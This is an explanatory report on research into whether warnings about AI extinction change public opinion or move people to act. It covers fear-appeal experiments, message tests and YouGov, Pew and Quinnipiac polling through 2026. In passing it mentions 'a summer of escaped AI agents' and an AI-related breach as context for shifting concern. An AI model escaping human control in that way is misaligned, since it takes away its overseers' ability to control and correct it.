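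The blogger Scott Alexander tried to reduce this problem in a 2016 experiment on his readers, described in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He used the last digit of each person's birth date to assign them one of five essays. Four argued that AI is a serious risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Only half the participants answered questions before reading, so the others had no earlier answer to raise. Both halves gave similar answers afterwards. Average concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and all four essays on AI risk did better than the placebo. A reader objected that people might still have been polite to a writer they liked, and the design could not rule this out.

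Alexander also tested his participants again a month later, which none of the other experiments on AI risk described here did. About two-thirds of the effect remained. Judging by a commenter's figures, more than a third of the participants had dropped out by then, and those who found the subject tiresome or upsetting may have been the most likely to leave. Most of his readers also already knew the debate well. The result shows that a long essay can have a lasting effect on people who like reading long essays, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of glancing at a headline.

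Research on other subjects also suggests that effects fade but don't disappear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people discussed political issues with a chatbot, and at least 36 percent of the change in their attitudes remained after a month. However, these conversations persuaded people considerably more than a 200-word message did.

A single follow-up after a month can't show whether the remaining effect is stable or still shrinking. If the effect on Alexander's readers had kept shrinking by a third every month, less than 1 percent of it would have been left after a year.

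## Do catastrophe messages win support for policy or move people to act?

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent of American adults told the pollster YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The following February, PauseAI, an international group that campaigns against the risk of extinction, held its biggest protest so far, in London. About 300 people came, according to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Although the poll and the protest took place in different countries, neither country had a mass movement against AI extinction.

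Catastrophe messages seem to raise support for regulating AI, but the evidence that they move people to act is much weaker, and messages about other harms may be better at prompting action. Most causes have more sympathisers than activists, because saying in a survey that you favour a law takes much less time than writing to a politician or joining a march.

### Threat without a remedy

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Health campaigners have long used fear appeals against smoking and drinking. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three ways people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, people may stop paying attention, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

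The communication researcher Kim Witte later tried to explain when people respond defensively and when they act. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* summarises her extended parallel process model, in which people judge both the threat and their efficacy. They judge the threat by how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. Efficacy is their belief that a proposed response would work and that they can help bring it about.

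If the threat seems trivial, people ignore the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* explains two ways they can respond if it frightens them. People who think they can do something about the danger try to avert it, which Witte called danger control. In what she called fear control, people who feel helpless try to get rid of the fear instead, for example by rejecting the message.

On Witte's model, an extinction warning that doesn't suggest a response should lead many people to avoid the subject. A smoker who hears that cigarettes kill can stop buying them, but someone who hears that AI may kill everyone within a decade has no comparable remedy. Even if they sign a petition, they may doubt that it will restrain OpenAI. On the same model, the warning should work better if it offers people a response they believe would help.

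Researchers have argued for decades about how often fear appeals fail. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. The main meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), supports the CDC's view. It found that fear appeals can improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and are particularly effective under certain conditions, according to *Misinformation lingers in memory*. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen found that fear appeals change behaviour at least when people believe they can protect themselves.

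*Misinformation lingers in memory* also reports that fear works better for something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than for something they must keep doing. If that holds for politics, a frightening message might be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them volunteering. Fear can also backfire. In one experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

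Even in health research, few experiments check what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine when the information they saw included a fear appeal.

### Lessons from climate campaigns

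Climate change is a closer match for AI than smoking or vaccination, because nobody can remove the danger alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of changing people's views and behaviour in 63 countries. Gloomy messages made participants more likely to share climate information, but no more likely to take on an effortful task.

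*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, an analysis of 51,224 participants from 60 countries, describes a deliberately tedious tree-planting task in which people could volunteer to search sets of numbers for particular combinations. People may have declined as much because the task was dull as because they were indifferent to the climate, so it is an imperfect stand-in for political action. But the gap between sharing and effort fits what happened with AI warnings, which have spread far more easily than they have brought people out to protest.

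Other climate research gives no simple rule about tone. Stanford researchers tested 17 kinds of message on 31,324 Americans and found that positive ones did the most to drive collective action (The Stanford Daily, *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026). A University of Geneva meta-analysis found that emotional messages motivate more action (Muser Press, *Emotional climate messages motivate more action*, 2026). The two results are compatible because emotional messages can appeal to hope as well as fear.

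### Fear, hope and support for a pause

Johanna Roniger compared hopeful and fearful messages about AI in an experiment for her Oxford dissertation. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All the articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

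The fear article's greater effect on perceived risk was clearest at the ends of a seven-point scale. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group, who read nothing. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of about 21 people in 300. The share of the article's readers who called the risk extremely low was a third of the control group's. Some readers may have defended themselves by dismissing the danger, but many more took it seriously.

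Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Each of the three groups that read an article supported this more than people who had read nothing. Support was highest in the hope group, but the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. An automatically generated summary under her post nevertheless presented the hope group's higher support as a finding.

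Her explanation of the hope article's effect fits Witte's model. Readers of that article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. But people who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation, so her results suggest that campaigners add a remedy to a threatening message rather than remove the threat.

The fear article had a clearer advantage when Roniger asked about a six-month pause in some AI development. It raised support the most, and people who felt hopeful after reading were less likely to want a pause. That makes sense, because someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to stop the technology. Campaigners who want a new regulator may therefore need a different article from those who want a pause.

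Readers of the hope and fear articles also said they were more likely to look for information about AI risks and talk about them in the next six months. These effects were small, and Roniger didn't check whether anyone actually did these things.

Her online summary gives no standardised effect sizes, so her results are harder to compare with those of other experiments. She acknowledged that she had "tested too many things without robust hypotheses". She used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could explain the results. Although she assigned the articles at random, she could not randomise how people felt after reading them, and those who felt afraid may have favoured regulation before they started. Lightspeed Grants, a funder close to the AI safety movement, helped pay for the study.

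Bad news about AI can win support for regulation without being about catastrophe. When Brodeur and colleagues told Americans about AI's harm to the environment, support for regulation rose and support for subsidising AI fell.

### A score of 14 out of 100

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tried to find out which of AI's harms would move people to act. Its funding proposal on Manifund described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act on that worry. It planned to show people messages about different harms, then measure what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

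The lab preregistered its plan for the trial, which it ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm scored highest on the lab's index of willingness to act, with 100. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

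The index seems to compare each harm with the most effective one, because the top harm scored exactly 100. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. The lab can't simply have set the least effective harm to 0 and the most effective to 100, because extinction scored lowest but still above 0. The post doesn't give the formula, which determines what a low score means.

Suppose, using invented rates, that 20 percent of people who read nothing sign a petition, compared with 40 percent of those who read about environmental harm. If the index measures the gain over reading nothing, a score of 14 means that reading about extinction produces 14 percent of that 20-point gain, or 2.8 points. The extinction message would then help a little, raising the signing rate to 22.8 percent. If the index compares the signing rates themselves, a score of 14 means that only 5.6 percent would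 sign after reading about extinction, so the message would put off most people who would otherwise have signed. The two interpretations would lead a campaigner to opposite conclusions about whether to mention extinction.

When a study compares many harms, chance can also produce some of the differences between them. If the lab used eight equal groups, as it had planned to use eight, each had about 430 people. Petition signing would then have to differ by about six percentage points between two groups before chance became an unlikely explanation. Extinction may really rank last, but the exact gaps between harms are less reliable.

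The lab offers advice to campaigners and raises money for that work, so it has an interest in research they will use. Its founder worked extensively with the climate activist group Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund is one of its donors. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, but it can't ensure that the text on environmental harm and the text on extinction were equally well written. The forum post's author is a technology founder who wants to build campaigns around concrete harms, so the result suits the post's argument too.

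The trial's timing may also have affected the scores. The lab noticed that participants' written answers expressed more anger about child safety during the week of a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make sexual images. The trial took place four months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and six months before Coxon resigned, so extinction might score higher now.

### Asking people what would move them

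The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI safety rules, reached a similar conclusion in the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by contacting a representative. This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. Jobs ranked highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk ranked lowest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

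The method only ranks messages against one another, so one would come last even if all 18 would move people to act. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single one, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health.

Messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. These messages can also describe a catastrophe, so the public may object more to a disaster's strangeness than to its scale. An AI that escapes human control is harder to picture than a weapon, whose purpose people already know.

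In Seismic's own focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore do best in the comparison and still lead people to prepare for other work rather than push for policy.

Participants in the Seismic test predicted their own behaviour, and such predictions can be badly wrong. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Facebook advertisements, run with Extinction Rebellion, with more than 350,000 users. People had told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions combined with pictures of climate damage worked best in the trial, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. Clicking on an advertisement is also a small act, but it is actual behaviour rather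 than a prediction.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why talk of extinction should fail: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they find it hard to care about things outside their experience. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations on AI messages. The fear article in Roniger's study raised both perceived risk and support for a pause, which counts against the idea that most people shut the message out.

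There is better evidence that concrete stories help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those that relied on statistics. A campaign about harm to children can include a bereaved parent's account, but no such account exists for human extinction.

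### A real incident in place of a warning

The research firm Engagious found that a real event could make catastrophe seem more plausible. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a message while they listened to it. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

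The July script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the quotes with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had never heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that warnings of future catastrophes no longer struck them as scaremongering, and called the persuasive effect "sizable".

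If that is right, the problem with extinction warnings may be that people find them implausible rather than too frightening to think about. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed opinion. They argue that it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, but it was a real event that helped Engagious's participants imagine worse ones.

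But the comparison between the two rounds is weak, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, and doesn't say how many people took part or how far their dials moved. It names no client, but it tries to improve the arguments for safety rules and calls the arguments for AI the "opposition script", so the work was evidently meant to help people who want regulation.

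Participants in July supported all six of the policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives liked these specific measures more than the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" She did not dispute the threat, but in Witte's model, doubting the remedy is enough to stop a frightened person from acting.

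### Should campaigners avoid extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that building a popular movement around catastrophe would be difficult and perhaps counterproductive. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends starting with harms that people can see, and cites a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. By comparison, PauseAI's largest protest drew 300 people.

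Signing takes much less effort than spending a day in London, so we can't tell from those two numbers which cause moves people more. The residents also had a realistic chance of winning, because a local decision could stop the data centre. Extinction may come last in these tests because people hear no convincing way to prevent it. To find out, researchers would need to test messages about jobs and about extinction, each with and without a remedy people believe in, which none of these studies did.

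Researchers who compare messages also give each one equal exposure, whereas in public some messages reach far more people than others. Suppose a message about data centres moves one in 100 of the people who see it, and an extinction warning moves one in 500. If the warning reaches ten times as many people, it will move twice as many. Coxon's thread had enormous reach, but it also blamed two companies and raised the possibility of a ban, so its effect can't be attributed to fear alone.

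Few warnings spread that far, and even a widely shared warning may not move people to act. A month after the thread, SmarterArticles described readers who took in the warning, perhaps mentioned it to someone, and then asked a chatbot to draft an email. This description is believable, though it is an essayist's impression rather than a measurement.

Average effects can also obscure the people who matter most to a movement. If a message about jobs persuaded 100 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and do nothing more, while a message about extinction turned ten in 1,000 into dedicated campaigners and left the rest unmoved, the jobs message would come first in a trial that counted signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues note that members of the AI safety community were themselves "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They reasonably treat these people as unusual, but a movement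 can start with such people.

The climate campaign behind the People's Emergency Briefing tried to get people who were already worried to act. Communities across Britain have screened its 50-minute film, usually with a discussion afterwards. *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), by CAST, a climate research centre that worked with the campaign, reports that 87 percent of attendees felt more motivated to act. The share who were extremely worried about climate change rose from 68 percent before the event to 83 percent afterwards.

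Among people surveyed in the first 80 minutes, 59 percent intended to contact a politician, compared with 74 percent of those surveyed after more than two hours, though this may be because the most committed people stayed longest. CAST also found that each extra screening in a constituency was associated with a 17 percent rise in the odds that its MP would sign the campaign's statement in a given week. Places with more screenings probably had more active residents to begin with, which would explain part of that rise. Still, the frightening subject did not paralyse this audience, who watched with others and had something to do next.

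A catastrophe message can also win over some legislators when it doesn't persuade most voters. ControlAI's team of three persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures while talking openly about extinction. Unlike most of the public, members of Parliament can act on such a warning directly by proposing or voting for a law.

Campaigns that win support by stressing other harms could also lead to legislation that no longer addresses extinction, as Leicht fears. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such campaigns could get no further than measures such as age limits for chatbots. They hope for measures that address both extinction risk and those other harms, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

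Britain's Online Safety Act is the forum post's best example of a narrow cause that grew. The death of Molly Russell, a girl whose social media feed had shown her harmful content, helped draw public attention to how platforms work. The law that followed covers much more than the content she saw, and the government has kept adding to it, but it is still a law about online services. Going from unsafe chatbots to rules on the most powerful AI models would be a bigger step, and the post calls that link "unproven".

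American states have passed such rules without waiting for a mass movement. In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed both a law on companion chatbots and SB 53, which requires the leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York followed in December, and in July 2026 Illinois added yearly independent audits. These laws are evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' view that policymakers will act only after people are mobilised around everyday harms.

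None of the three states requires an independent evaluation before a company releases a model. Developers are likely to resist such a requirement more strongly than a duty to publish documents, so passing one may take more public pressure. Engagious's groups suggest that people can support rules of this kind without believing in catastrophe, as long as someone describes the rules to them. A campaign that starts with jobs or children would therefore need to ask for those rules explicitly.

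## Did public opinion shift as the warnings spread?

Americans were about as worried about extinction from AI in April 2026 as they had been in April 2023, though their concern had fallen and recovered in between. By September 2026 liberals were much more worried than in 2023, while conservatives were not. Coverage of the warnings may have contributed to this, but the polls can't show that it did.

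### Three years of one question

Our World in Data, a statistics website, notes that most surveys about AI measure opinion at only one point in time, which makes it hard to tell how opinion has changed. YouGov, however, has repeatedly asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

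| Interviews | People surveyed | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first poll, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), came 12 days after the date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety released its statement later that spring. If these events raised concern, the effect did not last, because YouGov found slightly less concern in November. By the end of 2024, the share of people who were concerned had dropped to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, though it was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI.

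Concern then recovered, rising from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June (YouGov, 2025) and 45 percent in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The 2026 poll came three months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and five months before Coxon resigned.

Some of these differences are too small to mean anything, because each poll reaches a different set of people. Suppose that two pollsters each interview a simple random sample of 1,500 people, and that half of the public is concerned. In 95 percent of such pairs, the two results will differ by less than

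1.96 × √(0.25/1,500 + 0.25/1,500) = 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points. The 0.25 is the share who are concerned times the share who are not (0.5 × 0.5), and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that covers 95 percent of cases. A larger gap is unlikely to be chance alone.

Real polls need a larger gap than this because pollsters give some people's answers more weight than others' to make the sample match the population, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 3.5 points for a survey of 1,320 people, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.7. The same loss of precision would raise the 3.6 points in the example to about 4.6.

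YouGov gives margins of error of about 4 points for its two 2025 polls. A difference between them must therefore exceed √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, to be larger than chance would explain, and the six-point rise that spring barely does. The fall from 46 to 36 percent and the later rise to 45 percent are well beyond that threshold. The one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 is not evidence of any change.

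YouGov's survey changed between 2023 and 2026 in ways that margins of error don't cover. It sampled adults in 2023 but adult citizens in 2025 and 2026. YouGov said at the time that the extinction question in April 2023 was the last of three, all about AI. In April 2026 it was the last of 30 published questions, after others about deepfakes, weapons and people losing their jobs. The share who were not sure also grew from 13 to 18 percent. Among people who gave an opinion, about 54 percent were concerned in both years.

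YouGov also interviews people who have volunteered for its online panel, and they may feel differently about technology than other Americans do. This matters more for the level of concern than for the trend, since comparing polls cancels out any bias that stays the same.

YouGov's first poll followed the pause letter, so it can't show how worried people were before the letter. Pew Research Center (2026) has a longer record on a more general question, which is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38 percent were more concerned. The figure rose to 52 percent by August 2023 and has hardly moved since, with 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. The 14-point rise is the largest change in Pew's record and coincided with the first wave of warnings. But during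 those months people were also using ChatGPT for the first time and reading about cheating, deepfakes and lost jobs.

The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good followed a pattern more like YouGov's. It fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Fear of extinction may therefore have risen and fallen with general unease about AI.

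None of these pollsters found a drop like the one the Seismic Foundation claimed, from 67 percent concerned about losing control of AI to 36 percent. A 31-point drop is far too large to be sampling error, but a change in the question, the answer options or the group surveyed could produce one. The two figures therefore show a trend only if Seismic kept all three the same.

### Liberals and conservatives

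YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about extinction in 2023, at 42 and 45 percent. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

Results for part of a sample have larger margins of error, but a 19-point rise among liberals is too big to dismiss. Even with only 300 liberals in each poll, a gap of about 10 points would have been enough to make chance an unlikely cause. If liberals make up three in ten Americans, their change alone would add about six points to the national figure.

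Other polls from 2023 also found little difference between the parties. A YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked registered voters whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a report by a Florida radio station, says 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought it could. The research group Rethink Priorities found no partisan difference in support for a pause on AI research.

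Democrats' and Republicans' views had diverged before Coxon resigned. In February and March 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that March, reports that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI in general.

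The size of the partisan gap in September depended on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. The gap was smaller in a poll for Politico earlier that week, in which 70 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

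Trump has played down the danger, which may have discouraged his supporters from worrying about it. That could explain why conservatives' views didn't change, but not why liberals' views did. Liberals in Engagious's July focus groups were more receptive to industry leaders' warnings than conservatives were, so the same coverage may have affected the two groups differently. The people who call themselves liberals in 2026 are also not exactly the people who did so in 2023, which may account for some of the change.

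### The polls after the resignation

The Politico poll was one of the first after Coxon's thread. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent chose "almost certain" when asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate. About half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

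The first three groups add up to 63 percent, and some news outlets reported that figure in more emotional terms than the question had used. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented an estimate of risk as fear. Landymore (2026) reported the same result under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Someone can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it. In April 2026, YouGov let people choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious" while 23 percent chose "scared". Landymore's "now" also implies a change, but his article gives no earlier figure.

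Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found even higher concern, with 38 percent of Americans very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's March press release reported nothing on human survival, so there is no earlier figure to compare with this combined 73 percent.

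Quinnipiac asked people in both March and September whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September, and the share expecting more good was 34 percent both times. The big change came before March, since only 44 percent had expected more harm in April 2025.

A summer of escaped AI agents, followed by Coxon's thread, did not noticeably worsen people's expectations of daily life with AI. If the September poll was about as precise as the one in March, though, sampling error could hide a rise of up to about three points. The result is also weak evidence about whether people fear extinction, since a person may find a chatbot useful at work and still think that a far more capable system could kill everyone. Coxon told CNN roughly the same thing.

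These polls found more concern about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that even more worry about misuse. Coxon's warning was mostly about superintelligence and loss of control, so the public either did not adopt his priorities or had its own reasons for alarm.

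In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Coxon and Amodei had argued something close to this, but someone worried about jobs or electricity bills could give the same answer.

### How the wording changes the answer

A survey question is itself a frame, and small differences in wording can produce very different headlines about what the public believes.

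Some pollsters ask whether people are concerned and others ask whether they think extinction is likely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, in which 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without mentioning AI, and 9 percent included it.

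| What people said | Pollster or report | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | The Express Tribune | September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | April 2026 | 45% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov | February–March 2026 | 41% |
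| Likely that AI will make humanity extinct | Jain | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction, without prompting | Rethink Priorities (Britain) | After 2023 | 9% |

Wording explains only part of the spread in results, because the dates and populations also differ. People can be concerned about a possibility they think is remote, as parents are about a child choking. "Threaten human survival" is also broader than "cause the end of the human race", because it includes dangers that people manage to avert.

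The answer options also matter. In YouGov's April poll, 18 percent of people were not sure, but only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on human survival. Quinnipiac uses live telephone interviewers, and people may be less willing to say "I don't know" to a person than to tick a box. Leaving out everyone without an opinion reduces the gap between the two results from 28 points to about 20.

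Even polls that use the word "likely" can get very different results. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 53 percent of adults said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, nearly twice the share Jain found among voters eight months later. Surveying adults rather than voters can hardly explain a difference of 26 points. The phrase "at least somewhat likely" may attract people who have no firm view and want to say that it could happen.

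Naming AI in a survey question may also make extinction easier to imagine. AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, so more people should fear that "a technology" will end the human race than fear that AI will. Yet YouGov found 41 percent concerned about a technology and 45 percent about AI. The four-point gap could be chance, but it is odd that the general question didn't produce a much higher number, since 55 percent of Americans in YouGov (2025) picked nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. AI Impacts' surveys of researchers showed a similar pattern.

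Polls that list several dangers show how worry about AI compares with other worries. In the same YouGov poll, from August 2025, 34 percent picked climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. In April 2023, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did. Many of the people who worry about AI also worry about other ways the world could end, so the AI question alone could give the impression that nearly half the country is preoccupied with AI.

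YouGov's question also doesn't specify a time frame. Someone who expects catastrophe in 2090 can truthfully say they are concerned, even if they don't think AI will probably kill everyone within ten years. The polls therefore can't show how many people share Coxon's fear of disaster by the end of the decade.

Poll results also depend on which remedies respondents can choose from. When Public First offered two options, 48 percent said that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Many people who choose a pause over continued development would probably choose a milder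 option if they had one.

Advocacy groups sometimes explain a policy at length before asking about it. One question in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey (AIPI, 2026) begins by describing government tests of the most advanced models before release. It lists cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks among the dangers the tests would look for, then tells respondents what supporters of the policy think. The result does not measure what the public thought beforehand, because the question introduces the connection between AI and bioweapons to anyone who had never made it. This can still be a sensible way to find out how people might react to a debate in Congress.

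### Believing it and ranking it

Jain asked the same voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6 percent named AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it in their top two issues.

If 27 percent of voters expected AI to cause human extinction and 25 percent expected it without ranking AI among their top two issues, then about 2 percent both expected extinction and ranked AI. The other 4 percent who ranked AI did so without expecting extinction, perhaps because of jobs or data centres. So roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both numbers rough, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been barely more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

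Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which goes further than the data. People who had to choose two issues may have picked the cost of living and health care, with AI third. Some may think that no politician can prevent the catastrophe, and so have no reason to prefer one candidate to another because of it. Others may have answered "likely" as a first reaction, having never considered the question before a pollster asked.

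High numbers on extinction are evidence that people believe in the risk, but not that it is prominent in their minds. Jain's interviews ended on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and the resignation. Agenda-setting theory predicts that months of heavy coverage should have raised the share of people who named AI, which was 6 percent, more than the share who expected extinction, which was 27 percent. Repeating both questions would test that prediction.

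### Why a rise after coverage does not prove an effect

The share of Britons who told YouGov that AI was a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points in 2023, after six years of tracking. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) links the rise to press coverage, mentioning the Center for AI Safety's statement and calling the increase "no surprise" with such "sensational claims" in the newspapers. This explanation is plausible, but many Britons had also tried ChatGPT for the first time in those months, and seeing it write a decent essay may have been enough to worry them without any newspaper coverage.

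Measuring the effect of coverage requires an estimate of how opinion would have changed without it. Opinion was already changing by the autumn of 2026. YouGov's figure rose by nine points in the 16 months before April 2026, a little over half a point a month. If that rate had continued, the figure would have reached about 48 percent in September even without the resignation or the breach. A September poll at 48 percent would therefore be higher than April's but would only continue the earlier trend. This calculation is not a forecast, since opinion rarely moves in a straight line, but it shows why simply comparing polls from before and after the events could be misleading.

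The Hugging Face breach, AI's results in mathematics and the arguments over data centres could also have raised concern between the spring and autumn polls. The breach could have both raised concern and made editors more interested in Coxon. In that case, concern and coverage would have risen together without the coverage causing all of the increase in concern.

Public unease may also have produced some of the coverage, because editors give more space to stories their audience already cares about. Lambert's account of September, in which the public was already primed to react strongly, implies that news of the resignation spread so far because opinion had changed first.

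When a subject dominates the headlines, pollsters write new questions about it, and these questions have no earlier answers for comparison. The 73 percent from Quinnipiac and the 63 percent from Public First indicate the level of concern in September, but neither can show whether it had changed.

Interviewing the same people twice solves part of the problem, because a change in the results can't come from drawing a different sample. The Annenberg center did this in 2026, questioning 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July. A third round after September could have recorded how each person's views had changed and whether they had heard of Coxon. But people who had heard of him probably follow technology news, and might have been growing more worried for other reasons.

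A sharper comparison would use a survey already under way on 8 September. People interviewed in the days before the resignation should be much like those interviewed just after, since nobody chose the dates with Coxon in mind. A sudden difference between the two groups would be hard to attribute to data centres or to a trend lasting months. The difference would still combine the effects of his thread, Hubinger's reply and everything else that week, and it would show only the immediate response.

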